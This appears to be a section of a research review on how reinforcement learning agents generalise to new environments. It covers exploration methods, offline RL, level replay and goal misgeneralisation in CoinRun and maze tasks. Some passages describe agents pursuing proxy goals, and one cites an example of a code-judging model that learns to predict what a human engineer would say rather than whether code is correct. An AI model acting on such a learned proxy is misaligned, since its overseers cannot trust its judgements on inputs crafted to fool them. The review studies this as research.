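The result doesn't apply when the environments are similar enough. For any policy, the difference in value between two environments is at most $(\xi_r + \xi_{tr})H$. With 100-step episodes, identical dynamics and rewards that differ by at most 0.0001 per step, a policy's value can change by at most 0.01, so a policy that is optimal in one environment is nearly optimal in the others.

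The problem also becomes manageable under Strong Proximity, which requires the shared policy to be close to optimal from every state. The left-hand room in the example violates this condition, because no door there is best in both environments. If the environments also have the same deterministic dynamics, an agent can average, for each action, the best value achievable afterwards across sampled environments, and take the action with the highest average. The number of queries then grows only polynomially, however much the rewards differ.

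Malik and colleagues' lower bound is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that families of games or robots are usually this hard. It also concerns policies that see the same states in every environment, whereas a Procgen screen often gives clues about the level. However, the bound also applies to learning a feature map that would make generalisation easy, so learning better features first can't avoid the difficulty in the worst case.

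### Exploring a new level

An agent that can't know in advance what a new level requires can try to find out during the episode. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, first tested whether hiding a level's appearance would prevent memorisation. They trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes whose walls and goal it couldn't see. It solved 85% of the training mazes but did about as well as a random policy on new ones. An agent can solve a training maze by bumping into walls until it recognises the maze and then following a memorised route.

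They then trained agents to explore instead of seeking the game's reward. At each step, the agent earned the logarithm of the distance between the current screen and a similar screen from earlier in the episode, so it scored highest by continually reaching places that looked new. With 200 training levels, this exploration score was 1.7% lower on new levels than on training levels in Maze, 8.5% lower in Jumper and 4.3% lower in Miner. For agents trained on the game's reward, the gaps were 38.8%, 27.5% and 13.1%. The group suggests that exploration is harder to memorise because it doesn't depend on where the reward is.

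The ExpGen method combines an exploring agent with ten agents trained on the game's reward. If enough of the ten choose the same action, ExpGen takes it. Otherwise it explores for a random number of steps, which may bring it to a place where the ten agree again. ExpGen can train the ten agents with either PPO or IDAAC, which the previous section described. The next table gives scores on new levels after training on 200 easy levels.

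| Game | PPO | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 23.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

ExpGen with PPO solved 83% of new Maze levels and 74% of new Heist levels. The Heist result stands out because neither PPO nor IDAAC alone clearly beat the random-play score from Keshari's tests. Exploration added nothing to PPO in Leaper and Plunder, where most of the gain came from IDAAC. No method did well in Dodgeball.

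LEEP beat PPO in only three of the 16 games in this comparison. It scored lower in the other 13, where its training scores were also lower than PPO's, so it may have learned too little rather than overfitted.

ExpGen uses eleven networks where PPO uses one, so it could outperform PPO partly because of the extra training. But Zisselman and colleagues also trained a single PPO agent on a mixture of the game's reward and the exploration reward. With the best settings, this agent did better than ordinary PPO in Maze but worse than ExpGen.

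Exploration does little harm in a maze but can be disastrous near a cliff. The group suggests adding an ensemble of advantage estimates to reject dangerous actions. This safeguard would rely on these estimates in unfamiliar states, where they are likely to be least accurate.

*Explore-Go* (2024) starts training episodes with up to 200 steps of exploration, so that the agent learns from more varied starting points. On Procgen it appeared to raise test scores in only three games: BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot. In all three, other objects move even when the player doesn't, which would vary the starting points even if the agent explored poorly. The paper therefore speculates that its exploring agent was not exploring very well.

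*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) uses imitation, with no value estimates. It hides some information from the human experts, such as the shape of the hole in a task where a robot inserts a peg, so that they have to explore. Policies that copied these experts did better on unseen tasks than policies that copied fully informed experts. However, the information to hide has to be chosen for each task, because experts don't explore if too little is hidden and their behaviour becomes something like a random walk if too much is.

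### The moved coin

Exploration can help an agent that is unsure what to do, but an agent may also head confidently for the wrong place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels, far more than agents need to do well on new levels of the same kind. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When tested on levels with the coin in a random reachable place, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

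The group calls this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to use them to pursue something other than the reward it trained on. In a capability failure, the agent instead dies or gets stuck.

The raw success rate can hide the problem, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for an agent that couldn't see it. The standard agent may have done 3.63 points better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. A success rate of 59% is therefore very weak evidence that the agent was looking for the coin.

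Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of behaviour in other games. A mouse trained with cheese always in the top right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and needed keys to open them. After training on levels with twice as many chests as keys, it went out of its way to collect every key on levels with twice as many keys as chests, although half the keys were useless. Collecting keys was not a perfect substitute for opening chests even in training.

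### What the critic valued

In the original CoinRun levels, the coin, the end wall and the right-hand edge always appear together. A critic that responds only to the wall can therefore predict returns on every training level as accurately as one that responds to the coin, so fitting the values more closely can't correct the critic that relies on the wall.

Langosco and colleagues checked which of these features their critic used by comparing its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

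They then replaced the end wall with one the player could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it and carried on in all 114 tests. The researchers conclude that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being next to the wall. If so, the policy can generalise wrongly in a way that the critic's errors don't explain, and might do so even with a correct critic.

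PPO's actor chooses actions without using the critic's value estimates. Training episodes ended when the agent reached the coin by the wall, so neither the actor nor the critic was trained on the space beyond the wall. Their mismatch in the test shows that they extrapolate differently, which we might expect from two outputs trained on different targets, even though they shared most of their layers.

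### Looking inside a value network

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied what affected a CoinRun agent's value estimates. They used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a hidden layer raises or lowers the network's output, and grouped the results into features that detected objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

The network also made mistakes. Its estimated chance of success once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because it misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin. Another time, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% when the network misidentified the crouching player as a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

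The group checked that the features mattered by editing the network's weights to make it blind to buzzsaws. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed. When the group instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited agent failed because of them in 32.20% of levels. The network must therefore have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the feature that the researchers could recognise.

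In this agent, coins appeared to raise the value estimate, while in Langosco and colleagues' agent they had no measurable effect. The two results come from different networks and tests. Attribution on ordinary levels can't easily separate a response to coins from a response to coins beside a wall, because the agent rarely sees a coin away from a wall. Comparing images with and without the coin gives more direct evidence of the coin's own effect.

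Hilton and colleagues also trained an agent on only 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly during an episode, which suggests that it had memorised the time left, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. This matches what Raileanu and Fergus later saw in Ninja. To find out how the number of levels mattered, two researchers judged whether the features of agents trained on different numbers of levels made sense:

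| Training levels | New levels solved | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The judgements were subjective, and the two researchers sometimes disagreed widely. They could also partly guess the number of training levels from how smoothly the value estimates rose. The trend is large even so, but the moved-coin result shows that training on 100,000 levels doesn't help if none of them separates the coin from the end of the level.

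### How many levels need to be different?

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it and ran to the end much less often, and raising the share further helped more. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level also collected coins placed anywhere else.

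Agents needed more varied training in the maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. Agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they continued to rely on its usual location until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions in training may not prevent an agent from learning to always go to the corner. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and going to the corner is wrong in only 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes there then loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return may therefore produce this agent.

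In another version of the corner maze, agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept going to the wrong place until about 10% of levels had the cheese outside the corner. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only about 1% when the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. Favouring training levels where the agent fell far short of the best possible return lowered these thresholds in most cases. This method requires a way to generate the exceptional levels and a reward that is correct on them. Designers also may not know in advance which cues will mislead an agent.

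### Are these failures about goals?

Langosco and colleagues give a formal test for goal misgeneralisation. They compare how well two explanations predict an agent's path. One assumes that the agent pursues some reward, and the other assumes that it follows fixed responses to what it sees. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and the reward-seeking explanation fits better on average.

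In a small grid world, the test classified paths to the wrong square as goal-directed with a probability of 0.9999, compared with 0.07 for randomly wandering paths. However, the researchers wrote the rules that produced these paths, so the experiment doesn't show that the test would classify trained networks correctly. They also acknowledge that the test soon becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition depends on "low reward" without specifying how low.

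Researchers don't always distinguish the two kinds of failure. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains a policy as a decision tree, which people can read directly. The tree showed that the agent had not learned to look for the goal, which was always in the same corner during training. When the researchers moved the goal or the lava around it, the agent got stuck. They present this as goal misgeneralisation, but by Langosco and colleagues' definition, getting stuck looks more like a capability failure.

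The two failures may also have a common remedy. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and then plan how to reach them. It calls the split between goals and capabilities a sensible description of behaviour, but argues that teaching an agent to reject targets it cannot reach reduces both kinds of failure. An agent that recognises that a target is out of reach is less likely to pursue the wrong goal or to fail along the way.

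Describing the failure in terms of goals can also make the evidence sound more specific than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the CoinRun agent as ignoring the coin and navigating to the coin's original location. But when the agent could pass through the end wall, it didn't stop at that location. "Keep moving right" fits its behaviour better, and a fixed habit could produce that behaviour without any representation of a destination.

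Training can leave it ambiguous what an agent has learned, whether or not the agent has goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to judge whether code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what a human engineer would say about it. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different answers on code designed to fool the engineer.

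*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides the best evidence that something goal-like can carry over to new environments. Brown and Young trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

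These choices were consistent enough that some of them could be used to predict most of the others. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, with the difference between two scores setting the odds of choosing one object over the other. For example, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time, should choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Training did not require this consistency. However, the scores only summarise behaviour, and a network that approaches whatever looks most like its old target could produce a similar ranking.

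An agent's preferences also depend on details of its training. Shape usually mattered more than colour in these mazes, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' tests, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the new target didn't have. When the two targets shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

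## Does training on a fixed dataset carry over to new environments?

An offline agent trained on recorded play from some levels and tested on others can't explore the new levels while it learns, so its behaviour there depends on what it learned from the dataset. In the main benchmark for this setting, standard offline methods did worse on average than plain imitation of the recorded actions, which uses no value estimates. Researchers disagree about whether this poor generalisation comes mainly from the value function or the policy.

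### Imitation against offline methods on Procgen

Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built datasets from all 16 Procgen games. For each game, they trained a PPO agent on 200 easy levels and recorded a million steps of its play. They used 50 other levels to choose settings and 100 more for the final test. A second dataset mixed this expert play with play from an earlier version of the agent that scored half as much.

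One study compared imitation learning with BCQ, CQL and IQL, and with two transformers that predict the next action from recent history. Imitation had the best average score on both training and new levels, whether the data were expert or mixed. Every offline method scored below online PPO on new levels.

The result for mixed data is surprising because value estimates are supposed to help an agent pick out the good parts of flawed play. To check their code, the group also trained and tested agents on a single level. With mixed data from that level, the offline reinforcement learning methods matched or beat imitation in most games. They generally did worse than imitation only when the data came from many levels.

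The average also hides large differences between games. These are some of the scores after training on expert data:

| Game | Imitation: training | Imitation: new | IQL: training | IQL: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 12.36 | 7.85 | 8.48 | 1.66 |
| Climber | 8.27 | 4.91 | 5.22 | 2.33 |
| Heist | 7.78 | 2.42 | 5.02 | 0.58 |
| BossFight | 7.16 | 5.87 | 8.45 | 7.62 |
| FruitBot | 27.35 | 21.18 | 27.51 | 25.22 |
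| StarPilot | 20.91 | 17.69 | 24.11 | 22.88 |

In the last three games, IQL beat imitation on new levels, and its score fell less when the levels changed. In the first three, it already scored far below imitation on the levels in its own dataset. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that offline methods generalise badly because they avoid actions missing from the data, so they choose poor actions in unfamiliar states. That can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for low scores on familiar levels.

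Part of the pattern may come from how the agents choose actions. Value-based agents usually take the action with the highest estimate. Choosing actions in a similarly deterministic way lowered the scores of Keshari's PPO agents below random play in Miner and Heist, but not in FruitBot. IQL's score of 0.58 in Heist is far below the 3.15 that random play scored in Keshari's tests, which looks more like an agent repeating a useless move than one that has learned little. Testing the same offline agents with sampled actions would show how much the method of choosing actions affects their scores.

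Methods without a value function can also do poorly on new levels. The transformer that imitates recorded actions scored 11.10 on Miner's training levels, close to plain imitation, but only 1.53 on new ones. Neither method learns values, so the difference between them on new levels must come from something else, such as the network or the history the transformer takes as input.

The group found a similar ranking in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must buy a product that matches a written description. After training on human demonstrations, imitation learning scored higher on average and succeeded more often on 500 new descriptions than BCQ or CQL. Longer training improved all three on the training descriptions but made them worse on new ones.

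### More levels or more data

Mediratta and colleagues then increased the number of training levels from 200 to 100,000 while keeping each dataset at a million steps. Scores on new levels rose substantially for every method, and scores on training levels hardly changed. When they instead collected 10 million steps from the same 200 levels, both scores rose only slightly and the gap between them stayed about the same. A million steps across 100,000 levels is only about ten per level, so repeated experience of a level seems to matter much less than seeing many levels.

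Better demonstrations may explain some of this gain. The group trained a separate PPO agent for each dataset, on as many levels as the dataset would contain. An agent trained on 100,000 levels can't easily memorise them, so its actions probably depend more on what is visible on the screen. Such actions are easier to imitate on a new level.

Variety in the player's skill did not replace variety in levels. The group also sampled data from throughout a PPO agent's training, from its first random moves to its final policy. Every offline method trained on this data scored near or below zero on the normalised scale, even on the training levels and with 10 million steps.

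### Pooled data without level labels

Offline methods usually pool the data from all training environments without keeping track of which environment each step came from. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such a dataset is indistinguishable from data gathered in a single average environment. For a single decision in equally common environments, the expected reward of action $a$ in that average environment is

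$$\bar r(a) = \frac{\sum_c \mu_c(a)\, r_c(a)}{\sum_c \mu_c(a)},$$

where $r_c(a)$ is the expected reward in environment $c$ and $\mu_c(a)$ is how often the data-gathering policy took the action there. A good policy takes each action mostly where it pays, so the average can be far too high.

In one example, two environments look the same to the agent. The data-gathering policy nearly always goes up in the first environment, occasionally taking the middle action instead, and always goes down in the second.

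| Action | Reward in first | Reward in second | True average | Average in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Down | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An offline agent that learns from the pooled data will go up or down and earn 0 on average, although the middle action would earn 0.5. Collecting more data with the same policy wouldn't help.

Wang and colleagues connect this result to the success of imitation in Mediratta and colleagues' tests, but imitation would do almost as badly in this example. It would go up and down about half the time each, which also earns roughly 0. The example also depends on the environments looking alike, whereas a Procgen screen often shows what the player needs to do.

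Their remedy is to keep the datasets separate. An algorithm called PERM estimates a policy's value in each training environment, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, and chooses the policy with the highest average across environments. With $n$ training environments and episodes of $H$ steps, the policy's expected shortfall in new environments from the same distribution is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

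$$7\sqrt{\frac{2\log(6N/\delta)}{n}} + 2\bar U.$$

$N$ measures the size of the set of policies the algorithm can choose from, and $\pi^*$ is the policy with the best average return across environments. $\bar U$ is the total uncertainty penalty that $\pi^*$ is expected to incur in an episode, averaged over the training environments. The first term shrinks only with more environments, but more data from the same environments can reduce the second, which depends on how well each dataset covers the actions of $\pi^*$. This fits the Procgen experiments, where ten times as much data from 200 levels left the generalisation gap almost unchanged.

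The coverage term matters in the example too. If the agent assigns the worst possible reward, −1, to actions it has no data on, separate estimates correct the values of going up and going down to 0. But the middle action gets −0.5, because the data don't include it in the second environment, so the agent still won't choose it.

The guarantee is also loose. For PPPO, a related algorithm that updates a policy on one environment after another, the first term of the bound is $10H\sqrt{\log|\mathcal A|/n}$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $n$ is the number of environments. With 15 actions, reducing this term to 5% of the largest possible return takes about 108,000 environments, whereas agents trained online on Procgen needed at most about 10,000 levels to close most of their generalisation gap.

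### The case against the policy

An offline agent can meet unfamiliar states even in the environment that supplied its data. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) uses this simpler setting to examine three possible reasons why offline agents perform poorly. The value estimates may be wrong, policy extraction (the step that turns values into a policy) may use them poorly, or the policy may act badly in states it meets only at test time.

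To compare the first two causes, the group used methods that learn values without involving the policy, so different policies could learn from the same critic. They varied the amount of data for the critic and the policy separately. If a score rises with more policy data but not with more critic data, the policy is the bottleneck. The main experiment used 15,488 training runs in eight environments.

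They tested three kinds of policy extraction. The first, weighted imitation, is the method IQL normally uses. The second, direct maximisation, trains the policy to raise $Q$, with a penalty for leaving the data, much as TD3+BC does. The third samples several actions from an imitation policy and takes the one with the highest $Q$. The table gives some of the scores, averaged over all dataset sizes.

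| Task and critic | Weighted imitation | Direct maximisation | Best of sampled actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data, SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Robot arm from images, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |
| Large ant maze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Large ant maze, SARSA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Direct maximisation did as well as weighted imitation or better in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic. The choice of extraction method often mattered more than the choice of critic. The exception was the large ant maze, where a four-legged robot has to learn a long route from poor data, with a reward only at the goal. No extraction method achieved anything there with the SARSA critic.

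Park and colleagues give several reasons why weighted imitation is weak. It can only blend recorded actions, while direct maximisation can move somewhat beyond them. Its exponential weights also let a few samples dominate, since a weight of $e^{10}$ is about 3,000 times a weight of $e^2$. This led to severe overfitting on a small dataset. Because every weight is positive, the method can also raise the probability of bad actions.

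Their advice always to use direct maximisation goes too far, because Choi and colleagues found that a similar method failed on two expert datasets where weighted imitation did well. Choi and colleagues also added policy-improvement steps after weighted imitation, without changing how the IQL critics learned. This raised the return on a mixed-quality Hopper dataset but led to collapse on the two expert datasets. These results support the broader claim that extraction matters, but they don't favour one method everywhere.

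To examine the third cause, Park and colleagues trained IQL agents offline on six tasks and then let them continue learning online. They measured how far the agents' actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: those in the training data, those in held-out data from the same source, and those the agents visited themselves. In many tasks, the training and held-out errors stayed flat during online training, and only the error in visited states fell. That error was also the best predictor of the return.

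The agents' main weakness was therefore in states they reached on their own. This doesn't show that the policy was at fault rather than the critic, because online training can improve both. A better test of the policy is to keep the critic fixed and use it to adjust each action at test time:

$$a \leftarrow a + \beta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a),$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment. This improved the scores on many of the eight tasks the group tried, often by a lot. The critic must have contained useful information about those states that the policy had failed to learn.

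Broader data also helped. When the group added noise to the expert that gathered the data, the recorded actions got worse but the data covered more states, and the trained agents generally improved. None of these results come from tests in a new environment, and a critic that ranks actions correctly a few steps off the recorded path may still be wrong on a new map.

### Values that leak through walls

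Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, blame the value function instead. They study agents that receive a goal as an extra input and learn a value $V(s,g)$ for each state and goal. In a maze, this value should depend on the number of steps to the goal. But an ordinary network gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, so an agent that follows these values will walk up to the wall and stop.

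To find the cause, Kang and colleagues took two existing algorithms and swapped their value networks. The first algorithm originally used an ordinary network, and the second used a network whose outputs must behave like travel distances, so a detour can never be shorter than the direct route. The distance network greatly reduced the leak in the first algorithm, while the second failed to learn sensible values with the ordinary network. The network's structure, rather than the training objective, therefore prevented the leak. In robot manipulation, however, the distance network tended to do worse than the ordinary one.

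Their own network is less strict. It maps the state and the goal to points in a learned space and uses the distance between them:

$$V(s,g) = -\lVert \varphi_S(s) - \varphi_G(g)\rVert_2.$$

The two maps $\varphi_S$ and $\varphi_G$ are different. With a single map, the value of going from A to B would have to equal the value of going from B to A, which is wrong if, for example, a robot can drop off a ledge but can't climb back up.

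The full method, LAVL, also penalises large jumps in value between successive states and uses one policy to choose subgoals and another to reach them. It had the best or joint-best success rate on 20 of 22 datasets. The table shows average percentage success rates in the mazes. HIQL and OTA are earlier methods that also use subgoals.

| Method | Medium | Large | Giant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value network, no subgoals | 48 | 16 | 0 |
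| HIQL | 87 | 51 | 21 |
| OTA | 89 | 78 | 68 |
| LAVL | 94 | 85 | 85 |

LAVL differs from HIQL in several ways, so the table alone can't show that better values caused the improvement. The penalty on jumps also raised success in one giant maze from 35% to 95%. But the group tested a version that differed from HIQL only in the value function used to choose subgoals, and success on two maze datasets rose from nearly zero to over 80%.

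Both HIQL and LAVL extract their policies by weighted imitation, which Park and colleagues advise against. It was evidently good enough here once the values were accurate. The two studies also agree more than their titles suggest, because Park and colleagues found that value learning mattered most in the large ant maze. LAVL still solved only 11% of tasks with three cubes, and Kang and colleagues expect better policy extraction to bring further gains. Their agents reached test goals in the same mazes that supplied the data, so this study doesn't measure performance in new environments either.

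### Pessimism that respects symmetry

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, do test new environments. They question the common view that heavy pessimism prevents generalisation, arguing that its pattern matters more than its amount. In their main example, a robot arm with a shoulder and an elbow must reach the centre of a circle with its hand. The shoulder sits on the circle, and each shoulder position is a separate context. The agent trains with the shoulder in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and is tested on positions all around the circle.

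Rotating the whole scene doesn't change which torques are best, so the true action values are the same in every rotated version of a state. A pessimistic critic may or may not preserve this symmetry. Suppose two actions have true values of 1.0 and 0.9 in every position. Lowering the second value by 10 in all four training positions is very pessimistic but keeps the symmetry. Lowering it by 0.1 in one position and 0.3 in another is much milder, but it breaks the symmetry and can train the network to treat the positions differently.

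Both the paper's theorems concern a network that learns to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values, and both assume that the highest-valued action is already optimal in the training contexts. Weltevrede and colleagues measure pessimism as the largest difference between a true value and its pessimistic version.

The first theorem shows that the policy will be optimal in the test contexts with high probability if the pessimistic values respect the symmetry in the training contexts and the gap between the values of the best action and the best suboptimal one is large enough. The required gap depends on the network, the training states, the true values and the desired probability, but not on the amount of pessimism.

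The second theorem shows that milder pessimism can be worse. For some tasks, two sets of pessimistic values both give optimal behaviour in training, but only the far more pessimistic set is symmetric. Its policy is guaranteed to be optimal in the test contexts, whereas the policy from the mild, asymmetric set is guaranteed to be suboptimal there.

The proofs assume an infinitely wide network, because researchers can then calculate what training will produce. To check whether the results hold for ordinary networks, the group trained 50 networks on the arm task for each setting:

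| Largest pessimistic error | Symmetric: training | Symmetric: test | Asymmetric: training | Asymmetric: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

At the highest level of pessimism, the test return was 0.99 with symmetric values and 0.23 with asymmetric ones, but the asymmetric networks had already failed in training. The row above gives a fairer comparison, because both kinds of network played the training contexts perfectly. There, the test return was 0.99 with symmetric values and 0.68 with asymmetric ones.

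Increasing symmetric pessimism improved the test return. The first theorem suggests a reason, since lowering the values of bad actions can widen the gap between them and the best action.

### Making the policy consistent

In real offline training, the dataset determines which actions a pessimistic critic penalises. If the data come from an expert in one position and a beginner in another, the critic will penalise different actions in each. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore tried to impose the symmetry directly. They gathered data in only one position and rotated the observations by multiples of 90 degrees, a form of data augmentation that needs no new interaction.

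The usual approach adds the rotated observations to the training data. The alternative is a consistency loss, which trains the policy on the original data and also penalises any difference between its outputs for an observation and for the rotated version. These are the test returns of IQL agents, averaged over 20 runs:

| Data | No augmentation | Rotated data added | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
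| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

On suboptimal data, the consistency loss raised the return from 0.32 to 0.85, although results varied considerably between runs. Results for CQL were similar. Weltevrede and colleagues say the loss helps because it makes the policy treat rotated states alike, even where its actions are inaccurate. Applying the loss only to the network's last hidden layer was less effective on mixed and suboptimal data, because the output layer could still treat the rotated observations differently.

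The group changed only the actor's training in these tests. Augmenting the critic, or both networks, was no better. A policy can therefore generalise much better without any change to the critic's training, at least when the designer knows the right symmetry in advance, which is a strong condition. A designer who wrongly assumed that a robot behaves the same with normal and reversed motor wiring would train it to give the wrong command in one of the two cases. The arm task is also simple, and the theory doesn't cover transformations, such as random noise, that don't correspond to a real symmetry.

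### When each explanation applies

The most useful experiments in this dispute change either the critic or the extraction method and keep the other fixed. Park and colleagues improved the score on most of their tasks by changing only the extraction method, which shows that the old method had failed to make full use of good values. In those tasks, the agent stayed in one environment and the critic had learned enough to rank nearby actions. Kang and colleagues found that the values were the problem in long mazes with rewards only at the goal, where places that look close may be many steps apart. Changing only the critic improved the score there.

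The evidence for new environments is thinner and depends on what changes. Training the policy to be consistent can be enough when the new environment is a known transformation of the old ones, as with the rotated arm. When environments look alike but reward different actions, a critic trained on pooled data can rank the actions wrongly, and a policy that follows the critic more closely will repeat the error more reliably. The agent then needs data with environment labels and better coverage. If no single action does well in every environment, it also needs a way to identify its environment at test time.

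## Which training methods hold up best in new environments?

When an agent can interact with its training environments, its designers have options that a fixed dataset doesn't allow. They can choose which levels it plays, alter what it sees or how its body responds, prepare it for the worst case, or give it a way to work out which environment it is in. Each approach handles only some kinds of change, and most depend on value estimates that may be wrong.

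### Replaying levels with large value errors

Most agents draw their training levels uniformly at random. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, return more often to levels where the advantage estimates were recently large. After an episode of $T$ steps on level $i$, the level gets the score

$$S_i = \frac1T\sum_t \big|\hat A_t^{\text{GAE}}\big|.$$

In PPO, the GAE estimate is also the difference between the critic's value and its training target, so the score measures how badly the critic fits the level. The agent then picks a level it has already played with probability

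$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{\text{rank}_i^{-1/\beta}}{\sum_j \text{rank}_j^{-1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)},$$

where the highest score has rank 1, $c$ is the number of episodes so far, and $C_i$ is the episode in which the agent last played level $i$. On Procgen, $\beta$ and $\rho$ were both 0.1. The first term then gives 99.9% of its weight to the top-ranked level, although the ranking can change after every episode. The second term favours levels with old scores, which may no longer fit the current policy. Test scores improved only when the method used both terms.

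The idea is that value errors are largest on levels the agent is just learning to solve. On a level that is far too hard, the agent always fails, and the critic soon learns to predict this, so the error is small. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid mazes, the method moved gradually from easy levels to harder ones without any information about their difficulty. On one hard maze task, it scored higher on new levels after training on only 6,000 levels than uniform sampling did with access to all of the roughly 4 billion.

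Prioritised replay also seems to reduce memorisation. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game, then trained a linear classifier to identify the current level from features shared by the actor and critic. The classifier was right 49% of the time after uniform sampling and 35% after prioritised replay, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Their explanation builds on the problem seen in Ninja, where a critic can fit every level exactly only if it recognises the levels. A very small value error on a level can therefore be a sign of memorisation, and prioritised replay visits levels with small errors less often.

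Reducing memorisation did not always improve play. When Garcin and colleagues favoured the levels that were hardest to recognise, the classifier's accuracy fell to 19% and the generalisation gap shrank the most. But these agents learned much less in training and had lower test scores than agents trained with any other sampling method.

The score's main weakness is that a large value error doesn't always mean there is something to learn. If a level gives a reward of 4 or 0 with equal probability, a perfect critic predicts 2 and is still wrong by 2 at the end of every episode, so the level keeps a high score forever.

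### Choosing levels by regret

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, warn that scoring levels by value error can favour policies with highly variable returns. They prefer regret, which is the best achievable return on a level minus the agent's own:

$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi) = V^\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - V^\theta(\pi).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the level and $\pi^*_\theta$ the best policy for it. An impossible level has zero regret, because no policy can do better than the agent there. In regret-based environment design, a teacher looks for levels with high regret while the agent, or student, learns to reduce it. Training isn't guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, but if it does, the student has the lowest possible worst-case regret.

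A method called PAIRED estimates regret by training a second student and subtracting the first student's return from the second's. In a car-racing game, the teacher found simple tracks that happened to suit the second student, and the first student ended up driving badly even on easy tracks.

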